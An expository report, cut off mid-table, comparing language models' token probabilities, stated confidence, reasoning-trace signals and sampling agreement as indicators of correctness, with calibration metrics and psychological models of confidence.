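# Which of a language model's confidence signals track correctness: reasoning traces, stated confidence and token probabilities

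## Three ways to read a language model's confidence

A language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Confidence estimation tries to give each answer a score that tracks how likely it is to be correct. Researchers get these scores from three sources. Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer as it wrote them one at a time. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Trace confidence comes from the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer.

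The three signals can conflict on a single answer. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a model which of four antibiotics is least likely to strengthen the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner: (A) metronidazole, (B) cephalexin, (C) ciprofloxacin or (D) co-trimoxazole. The model answers B, having given that letter a probability of 0.55. When the pharmacist asks how sure it is, it replies 95%. Its reasoning trace runs to two pages, with "wait" and "maybe" throughout and a long digression on ciprofloxacin. The pharmacist, or a program acting in their place, must accept the answer, check it or block it. Accepting looks reasonable if the stated 95% is right, but the token probability suggests the answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The trace's hesitation is also a reason for unease, though it doesn't come with a number.

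### Token confidence

At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is 1 unless someone changes it. For a multiple-choice question, the simplest token confidence is the probability of the option letter. Logits of 0.2, 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3 for the letters A to D give probabilities of 0.09, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.06, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

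The divisor $T$ is the temperature. At $T=2$ the probability of B falls to 0.41, and at $T=0.5$ it rises to 0.75. B stays ahead either way, because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this to correct a model's confidence, a method known as temperature scaling. They found the single $T$ that made the known answers to a set of questions most probable under the model, then applied it to every later prediction. For one 110-layer image classifier, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points without changing any predictions. The method assumes that later questions resemble those used to fit $T$.

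Answers longer than a letter need a rule for combining tokens. Multiplying the probabilities punishes length, so many researchers normalise for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

$$c_{\text{tok}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

If an answer's four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.99, their product is 0.51 and their geometric mean is 0.84. The geometric mean doesn't penalise long answers for having more tokens, but it reduces the effect of the 0.6 token. In an answer that names a drug, that token may well be the one that carries the name.

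Token probabilities also depend on wording, which is only loosely related to truth. A model can split its probability between "cephalexin" and "cefalexin", two spellings of one drug, so each spelling scores lower even though the drug's total probability hasn't fallen. Conversely, a false sentence can score high because its words often appear together. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

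### Stated confidence

Getting a model's stated confidence requires only a prompt. Researchers usually ask for an answer and the probability that it is correct, from 0 to 100% or from 0.0 to 1.0. Small changes in the request matter, and Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested many of them in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They asked for the answer and the probability together or in two rounds, and for one guess or up to four, each with its own probability. They also tried a labelled scale from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted the labels to probabilities in two ways. One used the percentages that 123 people in a survey attached to such phrases, and the other used the share of answers under each label that were correct on a separate set of questions.

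A hybrid method is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This is the probability of a token in the model's judgement of the answer, not of the tokens in the answer itself.

When a model says it is 95% confident, that number is itself generated text. It may draw on the same evidence that picked the answer (a first-order model of confidence) or on a partly separate evaluation (a second-order model), a distinction psychologists have studied in people. Xiong and colleagues found that models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people talk. With so few values in use, an overseer has little to sort answers by. Stated confidence is not obviously more useful in agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty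 Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models over runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Trace confidence

"Trace confidence" covers four readings that have little in common except where they come from.

The crudest way to read a model's confidence is to measure the hedging in its reasoning trace, either by counting how often words like "wait", "maybe" or "perhaps" appear per hundred words or by having a second model grade how doubtful the trace looks. A hedge may concern a step that the model later settled, so the count doesn't distinguish resolved doubts from remaining ones.

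A rating given during the reasoning is closer to stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues prompted models to split a problem into steps and rate each one, then multiplied the ratings, $C = \prod_i C_i$. Ten steps rated 95% each give about 60%. Multiplying assumes that errors at different steps are independent, and it lowers the scores of long traces because of their length alone. Lin and colleagues show that assuming independence is unsafe for agents, because each step builds on earlier output and errors come in runs. Good calibration at every step therefore does not guarantee good calibration for the whole sequence.

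One can also average the token probabilities over the whole trace, ignoring its meaning. Another method is to stop the trace partway, append words such as "The answer is", and read the probability of each option letter. Repeating this at several points gives a curve, which may show that B was ahead from the first line or only after the passage about ciprofloxacin.

### Sampling agreement

Most comparisons include one more signal. The experimenter puts the same question to the model $M$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many of the sampled answers $\hat{Y}_i$ match the answer $\tilde{Y}$ under review:

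$$C_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

If three of five runs give the answer B, the agreement is 0.6. Free-text answers also require deciding when two answers count as the same, which Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to do.

The model writes a new trace on each run. Sampling agreement therefore estimates how often the model would answer B across all the traces it might write, whereas a token probability read at the end of one trace depends on what that trace contains. Sampling $M$ runs takes $M$ times the computing of one. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 samples and found that the gains leveled off as the number grew.

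### What an outside user of a closed model can obtain

Users who run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can measure its confidence in every way described so far. Users of the leading closed models have access to far less of the data these measurements require.

Token confidence is now largely unavailable. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, lists log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) as unsupported unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, so their users can get either log-probabilities or reasoning, but not both. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer it, so their users can't get log-probabilities at all. A user's history of the restriction, in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces it back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Anthropic's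 *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for code written for OpenAI's models, lists the log-probability setting as ignored and the matching field in the reply as always empty. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes a Google error message listing log-probabilities as unsupported for the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews.

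Users cannot see the raw trace either. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns it. Users can switch on a summary, which a different model writes and which is off by default for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers summaries, and Google's *Gemini が考えています* describes optional thought summaries for Gemini. Counting hedges in a summary at least partly measures the summariser's style. Users cannot cut the reasoning short either, because that requires writing the opening words of the model's answer, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists such prefilled answers as an error.

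That leaves stated confidence and sampling agreement. On Claude, the compatibility interface returns one answer per call and newer models reject any temperature below 1, so to measure agreement the user has to repeat the call at the default temperature and pay for each run.

### Calibration and discrimination

"Follows correctness" can mean two different things, and a signal can have one without the other.

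Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

so that of all answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

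$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

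Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

The Brier score mixes both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If one groups the answers by the confidence $c_k$ they received, and writes $n_k$ for the size of group $k$, $a_k$ for its accuracy and $\bar a$ for the accuracy overall, the score splits into three terms:

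$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution is the credit a signal gets for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no confidence signal can change it.

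A model that gives 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and its resolution is 0. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the overseer decide which answers to check. The table compares this model with two others that are also right on 70 of 100 answers, when the overseer has time to check 40, starting with the least confident.

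| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found in 40 checks (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 12 on average |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 24 |
| 99% for the same 60 answers, 95% for the same 40 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 24 |

The third model has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, and yet its confidence directs the checks exactly as well as the second model's. Someone with a few hundred graded answers could also repair it, by reading 99% as 90% and 95% as 40%. Nothing of the kind can help the first model, which gives the same number to its right and wrong answers. An overseer choosing between signals should for that reason care more about discrimination, provided that graded answers are available for the repair. (Temperature scaling is not quite a pure repair of this sort. With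 two options it leaves the ranking of answers alone, but with more it can reorder answers to different questions.)

Calibration still matters once the overseer sets a threshold, because poorly calibrated confidence can lead them to accept answers they should check, or the reverse. Let $p$ be the confidence that an answer is correct, $c$ the loss from checking it, and $L$ the loss from an uncaught error. Accepting the answer has the lower expected loss when $(1-p)L < c$. If $L$ is ten times $c$, the threshold is 90%, so the pharmacist accepts cephalexin based on the stated confidence of 95% but checks it based on the token probability of 0.55.

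Constant confidence also occurs in practice. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It was right 93.6% of the time and gave 100% confidence to every answer. The ECE of 0.064 looks excellent, but the stated confidence could not distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones.

### Why the early comparisons did not settle the matter

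By 2022, researchers had reported that language models' token probabilities were well calibrated after initial training on large bodies of text. Chat models are then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers, and this seemed to make calibration worse. Tian and colleagues confirmed the effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested whether stated confidence could be used instead. Across five chat models and three sets of factual questions, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often halving the ECE. With GPT-3.5 on the science questions of SciQ, asking for a plain stated number lowered the ECE only slightly, from 0.256 to 0.234, but requiring four guesses first lowered it to 0.065.

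Xiong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, compared with 0.927 for agreement across five samples. Agreement had a much smaller advantage in professional law (0.656 against 0.522). Methods with access to the model's internals did slightly better than those without (0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison). Kim and Kang also report that Ni and colleagues (2024) found token confidence to be the better signal for less common questions.

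The first two results conflict less than they seem to. Closed models did not supply token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated "the model's probability" as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer, which this report calls sampling agreement. Both teams therefore compared stated confidence with agreement, but Tian and colleagues found their clearest gains in calibration on factual recall, while Xiong and colleagues found theirs in discrimination on arithmetic. Their findings are close where their measures overlap. In Xiong and colleagues' averages for GPT-3.5, asking for several guesses gave a slightly lower ECE than agreement did (0.178 against 0.187) and a clearly lower AUROC (0.652 against 0.730). Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as the least confident answers are removed, a test of ranking that also depends on overall accuracy. On trivia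 and science questions, GPT-3.5's plain stated number and its sampled probability were nearly level on this test, while Claude 1's sampled probability was well ahead of its stated number.

In its main comparison, neither study read token confidence from the chat models it was ranking. When Kim and Kang later did so with open models, the same answer's score changed depending on the text that came before it. In some settings, the change was large enough to reverse which signal looked better.

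## Theory: cognitive models of why choice and confidence come apart

People also give more than one signal of how sure they are. Over a few hundred trials, an experimenter can ask someone which of two patches is brighter and then, each time, how confident they are. The accuracy of the choices shows how good the person's evidence was, but the confidence ratings sometimes shift when accuracy does not. Psychologists have built mathematical models of how this happens, most of them simple enough to work through by hand. These models make different predictions about a language model's token confidence and stated confidence.

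Accuracy and confidence usually rise and fall together, so most experiments cannot show what confidence depends on. Choice-confidence dissociations are more informative, and the literature on them now includes well over 50 studies of vision. In a review of that literature, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev (2026) counts a result as a dissociation when one condition produces higher confidence than another at equal or lower accuracy. Overconfidence alone does not qualify. Someone who says 90% and is right 70% of the time may just tend to give high ratings. That habit would raise their ratings in every condition, so it cannot explain why they are more confident in one condition than in another they find equally hard.

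### Dissociations in human experiments

Perhaps the earliest example is a 1981 memory experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving. People studied pictures and then picked the studied picture out of a pair. In some pairs the wrong picture was a lookalike of the right one, while in others it resembled a different studied picture that was absent from the test. People were more accurate but less confident on the lookalike pairs. Other researchers have since replicated the finding many times.

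Much of the later work concerned fluency, the feeling that a mental task is easy. Rhodes and Castel found in 2008 that people expected to remember words in large type better than words in small type, though type size barely affected recall. Gill and colleagues found in 1998 that people with a richer picture of someone else were more confident, but no more accurate, when predicting that person's questionnaire answers. Both studies asked for predictions, which may work somewhat differently from confidence in a choice already made.

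Vision experiments allow tighter control. Koizumi and colleagues (2015) laid a left-tilted patch of stripes over a right-tilted one and asked people which had the higher contrast. Both patches were faint in one condition and strong in the other, with contrasts chosen so that people were right equally often in both conditions. People were more confident when the patches were strong. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design with a cloud of moving dots. In the strong condition, 15% of the dots moved in the wrong direction. A larger share moved in the right direction, and a staircase, a rule that adjusts difficulty to the person's performance, set that share to keep accuracy on target. The strong condition thus contains more evidence for both the right answer and the wrong one.

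Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, added noise to the evidence instead. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right, and in the volatile condition the share that did so varied from frame to frame around an unchanged average. People and monkeys chose faster and with more confidence when the motion was volatile. Their accuracy fell slightly, a drop the team could not detect in any single subject of the reaction-time task but saw clearly when they pooled subjects and tasks. Lower accuracy cannot explain higher confidence, so the results still show a dissociation between the two.

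Dozens of studies have found that stronger stimuli bring more confidence, but some experiments have found the reverse. Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017), in *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, asked 20 people whether eight coloured shapes were on average more red or more blue. The experimenters made the task harder by moving the average towards purple or by mixing the colours more widely. According to Rahnev, even at equal accuracy, people were less confident when the average was clearly red or blue but the colours varied widely than when the average was closer to purple and the colours varied little. People may discount extreme colours when they average, but later modelling suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Spence and colleagues (2016) found a similar reversal with dots drifting upwards, slightly left or right of vertical,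 and nobody has a firm explanation.

The set of options can also affect confidence and accuracy differently. Comay and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the largest of two or three shapes. When two shapes were close in size, adding a third that was clearly smaller raised confidence without changing accuracy. Xue and colleagues (2024) asked people which of three colours had the most dots. People were more accurate but less confident with counts of 98, 72 and 72 than with counts of 98, 84 and 48.

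Confidence can depend on things that have nothing to do with the question. An easy trial raises confidence on the next one, even if it is a different task. False feedback during training about how someone compares with other people changes their later confidence but not their accuracy. In *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, Benwell, Beyer and colleagues (2023) found that 37 people judging tilted stripes tended to repeat both their last choice and their last confidence rating, and that this tendency was stronger for confidence.

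### The first-order model

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions under noise, provides the simplest model of confidence. Suppose the stimulus $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. The observer does not see $s$ itself, only the evidence

$$d = s + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1),$$

and answers "+" if $d$ is positive and "−" if it is negative. Bayes' rule turns the same $d$ into odds:

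$$\frac{P(s=+1\mid d)}{P(s=-1\mid d)} = \frac{e^{-(d-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(d+1)^2/2}} = e^{2d}$$

The probability that the chosen answer is correct is therefore

$$P(\text{correct}\mid d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|d|}}.$$

The sign of the evidence $d$ determines the observer's choice, and its size $|d|$ determines the confidence. Confidence is 0.73 if $|d|=0.5$ and 0.98 if $|d|=2$. This observer is right 84% of the time.

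Confidence in this model cannot fall below 0.5, because the observer always chooses the answer that the evidence favours. If the observer also knows the signal and noise in each condition and applies the right formula, average confidence equals accuracy, so two equally accurate conditions cannot differ in average confidence. Explaining the experiments above therefore requires changing either the evidence behind the rating or the formula that converts it into confidence.

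### The folded-X pattern

The first-order model makes a less obvious prediction about errors. Let the stimulus be $+\theta$ or $-\theta$, where the strength $\theta$ varies from trial to trial and the observer cannot tell which strength is present. Write $x=|d|$ for the size of the evidence. Among trials of strength $\theta$, the probability density of $x$ is proportional to

$$e^{-x^2/2+\theta x}\ \text{ on correct trials}, \qquad e^{-x^2/2-\theta x}\ \text{ on errors}.$$

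Raising $\theta$ therefore shifts correct trials towards large $x$ and errors towards small $x$. At $\theta=0$ the average size is 0.80 for both. At $\theta=1$ it is 1.29 on correct trials and 0.53 on errors, and at $\theta=2$ it is 2.06 and 0.37. When the stimulus is strong, noise rarely pushes the evidence to the wrong side of zero, and when it does, the evidence usually lands close to zero. Since confidence increases with $x$, it rises with $\theta$ on correct trials and falls on errors. On a graph, the two lines start at the same point and spread apart like an X folded in half, which gives the pattern its name.

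As a task gets easier, people often become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their errors, a pattern called the folded X. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025), average confidence on correct trials rose from 3.39 in a difficult condition to 3.66 in an easy one, while confidence on errors fell from 2.74 to 2.68. The researchers also computed confidence from the outputs of neural networks in seven ways, including softmax, and all seven reproduced the pattern. Researchers have since looked for a folded X in language models, but finding one would therefore be little help in determining how a model computes its confidence. Simulations in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) had also produced the pattern in first-order, post-decisional and second-order models.

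The absence of a folded X does not rule out sound confidence either. The derivation assumed that observers cannot tell how strong the stimulus is. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, dropped that assumption. Their example is a driver in heavy rain who is unsure whether a traffic light is red or green but can see that the rain makes the colour hard to judge. An observer who knows $\theta$ should report $1/(1+e^{-2\theta|d|})$. At the average $|d|$ for errors, this is about 0.65 when $\theta=0.5$ and about 0.8 when $\theta=2$, so confidence on errors now rises with stimulus strength. Rausch and Zehetleitner call this the double increase pattern. A language model may well be able to judge a question's difficulty from its wording, so either pattern would be compatible with good use of its evidence.

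### Evidence that arrives after the choice

Post-decisional models keep the first-order formula but let evidence continue to accumulate after the answer:

$$X_{\text{conf}} = X_{\text{act}} + X_{\text{new}}$$

Here $X_{\text{act}}$ is the evidence used to make the choice and $X_{\text{new}}$ is a further sample. Suppose $X_{\text{act}}=0.5$, so the observer answers "+" with a confidence of 0.73. If $X_{\text{new}}=-1$, the total is $-0.5$ and the probability of "+" drops to 0.27. The observer has already answered, but now thinks the answer is probably wrong. People do catch their own mistakes this way, often very quickly, and the first-order model cannot account for it.

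Many experiments leave time for such late evidence. In *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, 28 people judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence one second later, after seeing either a blank screen or more motion. Their ratings showed the patterns that a statistical calculation of confidence predicts, but a post-decisional model also predicts these patterns in this design.

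Rahnev doubts that late evidence explains many of the findings in the wider literature. Samaha and Denison (2022) found that late evidence does not explain the extra confidence in strong stimuli, and several other studies give reason to doubt that people routinely use it. In one, magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex raised confidence without affecting accuracy, even when the pulse came only 200 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

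### Positive evidence and neglected variance

Positive-evidence bias was long the favourite explanation of results like those of Koizumi and colleagues. On this account, people weigh the evidence for both options when they choose, but base their confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose. Strengthening both patches of stripes leaves the choice as hard as before but adds evidence for whichever patch they choose, so their confidence goes up.

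In its pure form, the positive-evidence account can predict higher confidence on harder choices, whereas people are more confident on easier ones. Rahnev simulated an observer choosing which of two circles had more dots, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 15 on each count. The observer is right 83% of the time with 100 dots against 80, and 52% of the time with 100 against 99. If it reports high confidence whenever the noisy count for the chosen circle exceeds 110, it does so on 27% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones, because the larger of two noisy counts tends to be higher when the true counts are similar. A rule based on the difference between the counts gives the correct order, with high confidence on 64% of the easy trials and 48% of the hard ones. When Shekhar and Rahnev compared 13 models of confidence in three experiments, the positive-evidence model ranked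 12th, 11th and 2nd.

Rahnev prefers another explanation, variance neglect. If one condition has signal 1 and noise 1, and another has signal 2 and noise 2, accuracy is 84% in both. An observer who reports high confidence whenever $|d|$ exceeds 1.5, regardless of the noise, will do so on 31% of trials in the quiet condition and 64% in the noisy one. An observer who partly adjusts the cutoff for the noise will show a smaller difference. Zylberberg and colleagues explain the volatile dots similarly: noise pushes the accumulated evidence away from zero sooner, to levels that usually mean a strong signal.

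Rahnev helped to introduce this idea in 2011 and is not a neutral judge of it, but the evidence for it is not only behavioural. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) tested three neural-network architectures, whose internal evidence they could inspect, and all three showed human-like dissociations between choice and confidence. Strong stimuli produced more variable internal evidence, and confidence rose with that variability. However, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), who also proposed that people overlook noise in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, found that participants responded more slowly when the display was more variable, whereas Zylberberg and colleagues' accumulation model predicts faster responses.

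The bias may also be a sensible result of experience. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained neural networks to classify images and to predict, through a separate output, whether each classification was correct. The training images varied in contrast and noise. The networks became more confident when signal and noise increased together, even though accuracy stayed the same and they had not been explicitly trained to show this bias. Changing the mix of training images changed the bias. Choice and confidence still depended on a common internal variable. So a change in a language model's stated confidence without a change in its accuracy is not enough to show that the model evaluates its answers through a separate process from the one that produces them.

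### Metacognitive noise

A rating can also reflect the evidence inaccurately. Models with metacognitive noise add a random error $\eta$ when the observer converts evidence into confidence, so the rating depends on $|d|+\eta$ instead of $|d|$. Confidence then separates right answers from wrong ones less well, though the choices are just as accurate.

This kind of noise is common in people but seldom explains a dissociation between conditions. Rahnev points out that random errors average out over many trials, so they do not make one condition's ratings reliably higher than another's. Noise can explain a dissociation if it differs between conditions, as Boldt and colleagues proposed in 2025 for the coloured shapes.

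### The second-order model

Fleming and Daw treat confidence in one's own choice like confidence in someone else's. One sample of evidence, $X_{\text{act}}$, makes the choice. A second, $X_{\text{conf}}$, serves to judge it. Both come from the same stimulus, and their noise has correlation $\rho$. With unit noise in each,

$$\begin{pmatrix}X_{\text{act}}\\ X_{\text{conf}}\end{pmatrix} \sim N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}s\\ s\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

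The judging side has access to $X_{\text{conf}}$ and to the chosen answer $a$, but not to $X_{\text{act}}$. It has to infer how good the evidence behind the choice was:

$$P(s\mid X_{\text{conf}},a)\;\propto\; P(X_{\text{conf}}\mid s)\,P(a\mid X_{\text{conf}},s)$$

If the correlation is 0.6, the choice is "+" and the confidence sample is $-1$, then the probability that the stimulus was "+", given the sample alone, is $1/(1+e^{2})=0.119$. The next step is to calculate how likely the choice "+" was under each stimulus. Given $X_{\text{conf}}$ and $s$, the choice sample has mean $s+\rho(X_{\text{conf}}-s)$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. Its standard deviation here is 0.8, and its mean is $-0.2$ if the stimulus was "+" and $-1$ if it was "−".

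| | Stimulus was + | Stimulus was − |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the confidence sample alone | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Probability of choosing "+", given that sample | 0.401 | 0.106 |
| Product | 0.048 | 0.093 |

Confidence in the answer is $0.048/(0.048+0.093)=0.34$, which is below 0.5, so the system has detected a likely error. Confidence does not fall to 0.12 because the choice was made with information that the judging side lacks, and so counts as evidence for the answer. At these settings, the system's confidence is below 0.5 for about 30% of its errors and about 3% of its correct answers.

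How well confidence distinguishes right choices from wrong ones depends on the noise in the confidence sample, $X_{\text{conf}}$, and on its correlation with $X_{\text{act}}$. If $X_{\text{conf}}$ has less noise than $X_{\text{act}}$, confidence can distinguish them better than expected from the choices alone. If the noise is equal and the correlation approaches 1, the model reduces to the first-order one, and error detection disappears because both samples contain the same errors.

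The model also predicts that making a choice changes later confidence. People who rate their confidence after choosing should distinguish correct choices from incorrect ones better than people who rate it beforehand, and should be less confident overall. Fleming and Daw found that, in a published anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, ratings given after the choice did distinguish them better. Those ratings were also lower, but the difference was not significant.

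Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020), in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, tested the idea directly. People judged whether more dots were red or green, and reported their confidence either before or after pressing a key to answer. After adjusting for task performance, confidence tracked accuracy better when the key press came first. The effect was small in each of two experiments, with 15 and 19 people, and clearer when the team combined them. Without that adjustment, type-2 sensitivity did not differ significantly in either experiment. The results give modest support to the second-order model.

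### The case for a common mechanism

In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) argue that much of the apparent evidence for a separate evaluation comes from timing. Their four subjects watched moving dots and pushed a handle towards one of four targets. Each target combined a direction (left or right) with a confidence level (high or low), so a single movement reported both choice and confidence. The dots vanished when the hand moved, but roughly the last 400 milliseconds of dot motion had not yet influenced the decision.

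Subjects changed course on the way to a target on 2% to 9% of trials, and they changed their confidence more often than their direction. A single process of accumulating evidence explained the initial choices, their timing and their confidence, and it also explained the revisions if it continued a little longer.

The team then paired each subject's initial choice with their final confidence, as if the experiment had asked for the choice first and the confidence afterwards. Final confidence separated right from wrong initial choices better than initial confidence had, and the improvement was statistically reliable in 13 of 19 comparisons. Someone who saw only these pairs might have inferred a second-order system, though the subjects had just used a little more of the same evidence.

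The model explained why three of the four subjects were more confident in their errors when the motion was strong, contrary to the folded X, in which confidence in errors falls as evidence gets stronger. Strong motion leads to fast decisions, and in this model fast decisions bring more confidence. However, the model overestimated confidence for the weakest motion, and four subjects are too few to establish how confidence works in general.

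The two camps still disagree about whether the choice itself adds information. It adds none if the observer retains all the evidence behind it. Fleming and Daw accept this, but note that people forget evidence, and someone who remembers only their answer can reasonably treat it as a clue. The common-mechanism view also implies that a person who could choose again would follow their revised confidence. Experiments that allow only one answer cannot test this.

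### Type-2 sensitivity and meta-d′

Telling "+" from "−" is the type-1 task, and judging whether one's own answer was right is the type-2 task. Psychologists call discrimination "type-2 sensitivity". The AUROC is one measure of it, but it depends on how hard the questions are, which is a drawback for comparisons. A perfect first-order observer who is right 69% of the time has an AUROC of 0.66. If a clearer stimulus makes the same observer right 84% of the time, the AUROC rises to 0.80, even though the observer is no better at judging its evidence.

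Meta-d′ corrects for this. In signal detection theory, d′ is the distance between the averages of the two evidence distributions, in units of their standard deviation. It is 2 for the observer with stimuli of $+1$ and $-1$ and unit noise. Benwell and colleagues explain meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal first-order observer with the same response bias would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratings are as informative about correctness as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5. Researchers report the difference or the ratio, here 0.75, as metacognitive efficiency. A ratio below 1 means that confidence has lost information that the choice used, while one above 1 suggests that confidence drew on information that the choice did not use.

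Researchers who calculate this measure for language models first have to check that its conditions hold. Its standard form requires a choice between two options, so d′ cannot be calculated for free-text answers. It also assumes normally distributed evidence with equal variance for both options. The ratio becomes unstable when accuracy is near chance, because d′ is then close to zero, and nearly perfect accuracy leaves too few errors to fit the model. Van den Berg and colleagues called meta-d′ "not well behaved" when evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and used odds ratios instead.

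The same meta-d′ value can also have different causes. In Fleming and Daw's model, a noisier confidence sample or a higher correlation between the samples lowers meta-d′, and late evidence can raise it. Webb and colleagues reproduced a human experiment in which one stimulus had a fixed contrast and the other varied. When people gave the fixed-contrast stimulus as their answer, meta-d′ fell as d′ rose. Like the AUROC, meta-d′ does not measure calibration.

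### What the models predict for language models

Applying these models to language models requires a hypothesis: token confidence is the evidence behind the choice, and stated confidence is the later report. No human experiment can show that this is true. It does have some mathematical appeal. For two options with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, where the first is higher, softmax at temperature 1 gives the first a probability of

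$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}},$$

which is the first-order formula with the gap between the logits in place of $2|d|$. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves $p_1$ unchanged. Token confidence therefore cannot show a positive-evidence bias over the logits themselves, whereas stated confidence could.

Language models fit these cognitive models only loosely in other respects. Token confidence may fall below 0.5 without any second evaluation, because random sampling can pick the less likely letter. When someone asks a model how sure it is, the network processes the question and its own answer again, which could add evidence, but the model may also just produce "95%" because training made that reply common. A reasoning trace looks a little like evidence accumulating before a choice. However, each sentence in a trace influences the next, whereas the dots in van den Berg and colleagues'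 experiment supplied new evidence from outside.

The table gives the predictions for a two-option question if the hypothesis holds and the model chooses the likelier option.

| Model | Discrimination of stated confidence, compared with token confidence | Can stated confidence fall below 50%? | Result that would support the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The same | No | Stated confidence is a rescaled copy of token confidence, whether the model answers before or after rating |
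| First-order with metacognitive noise | Worse | Only by chance | Averaging repeated ratings of one answer brings the two rankings closer |
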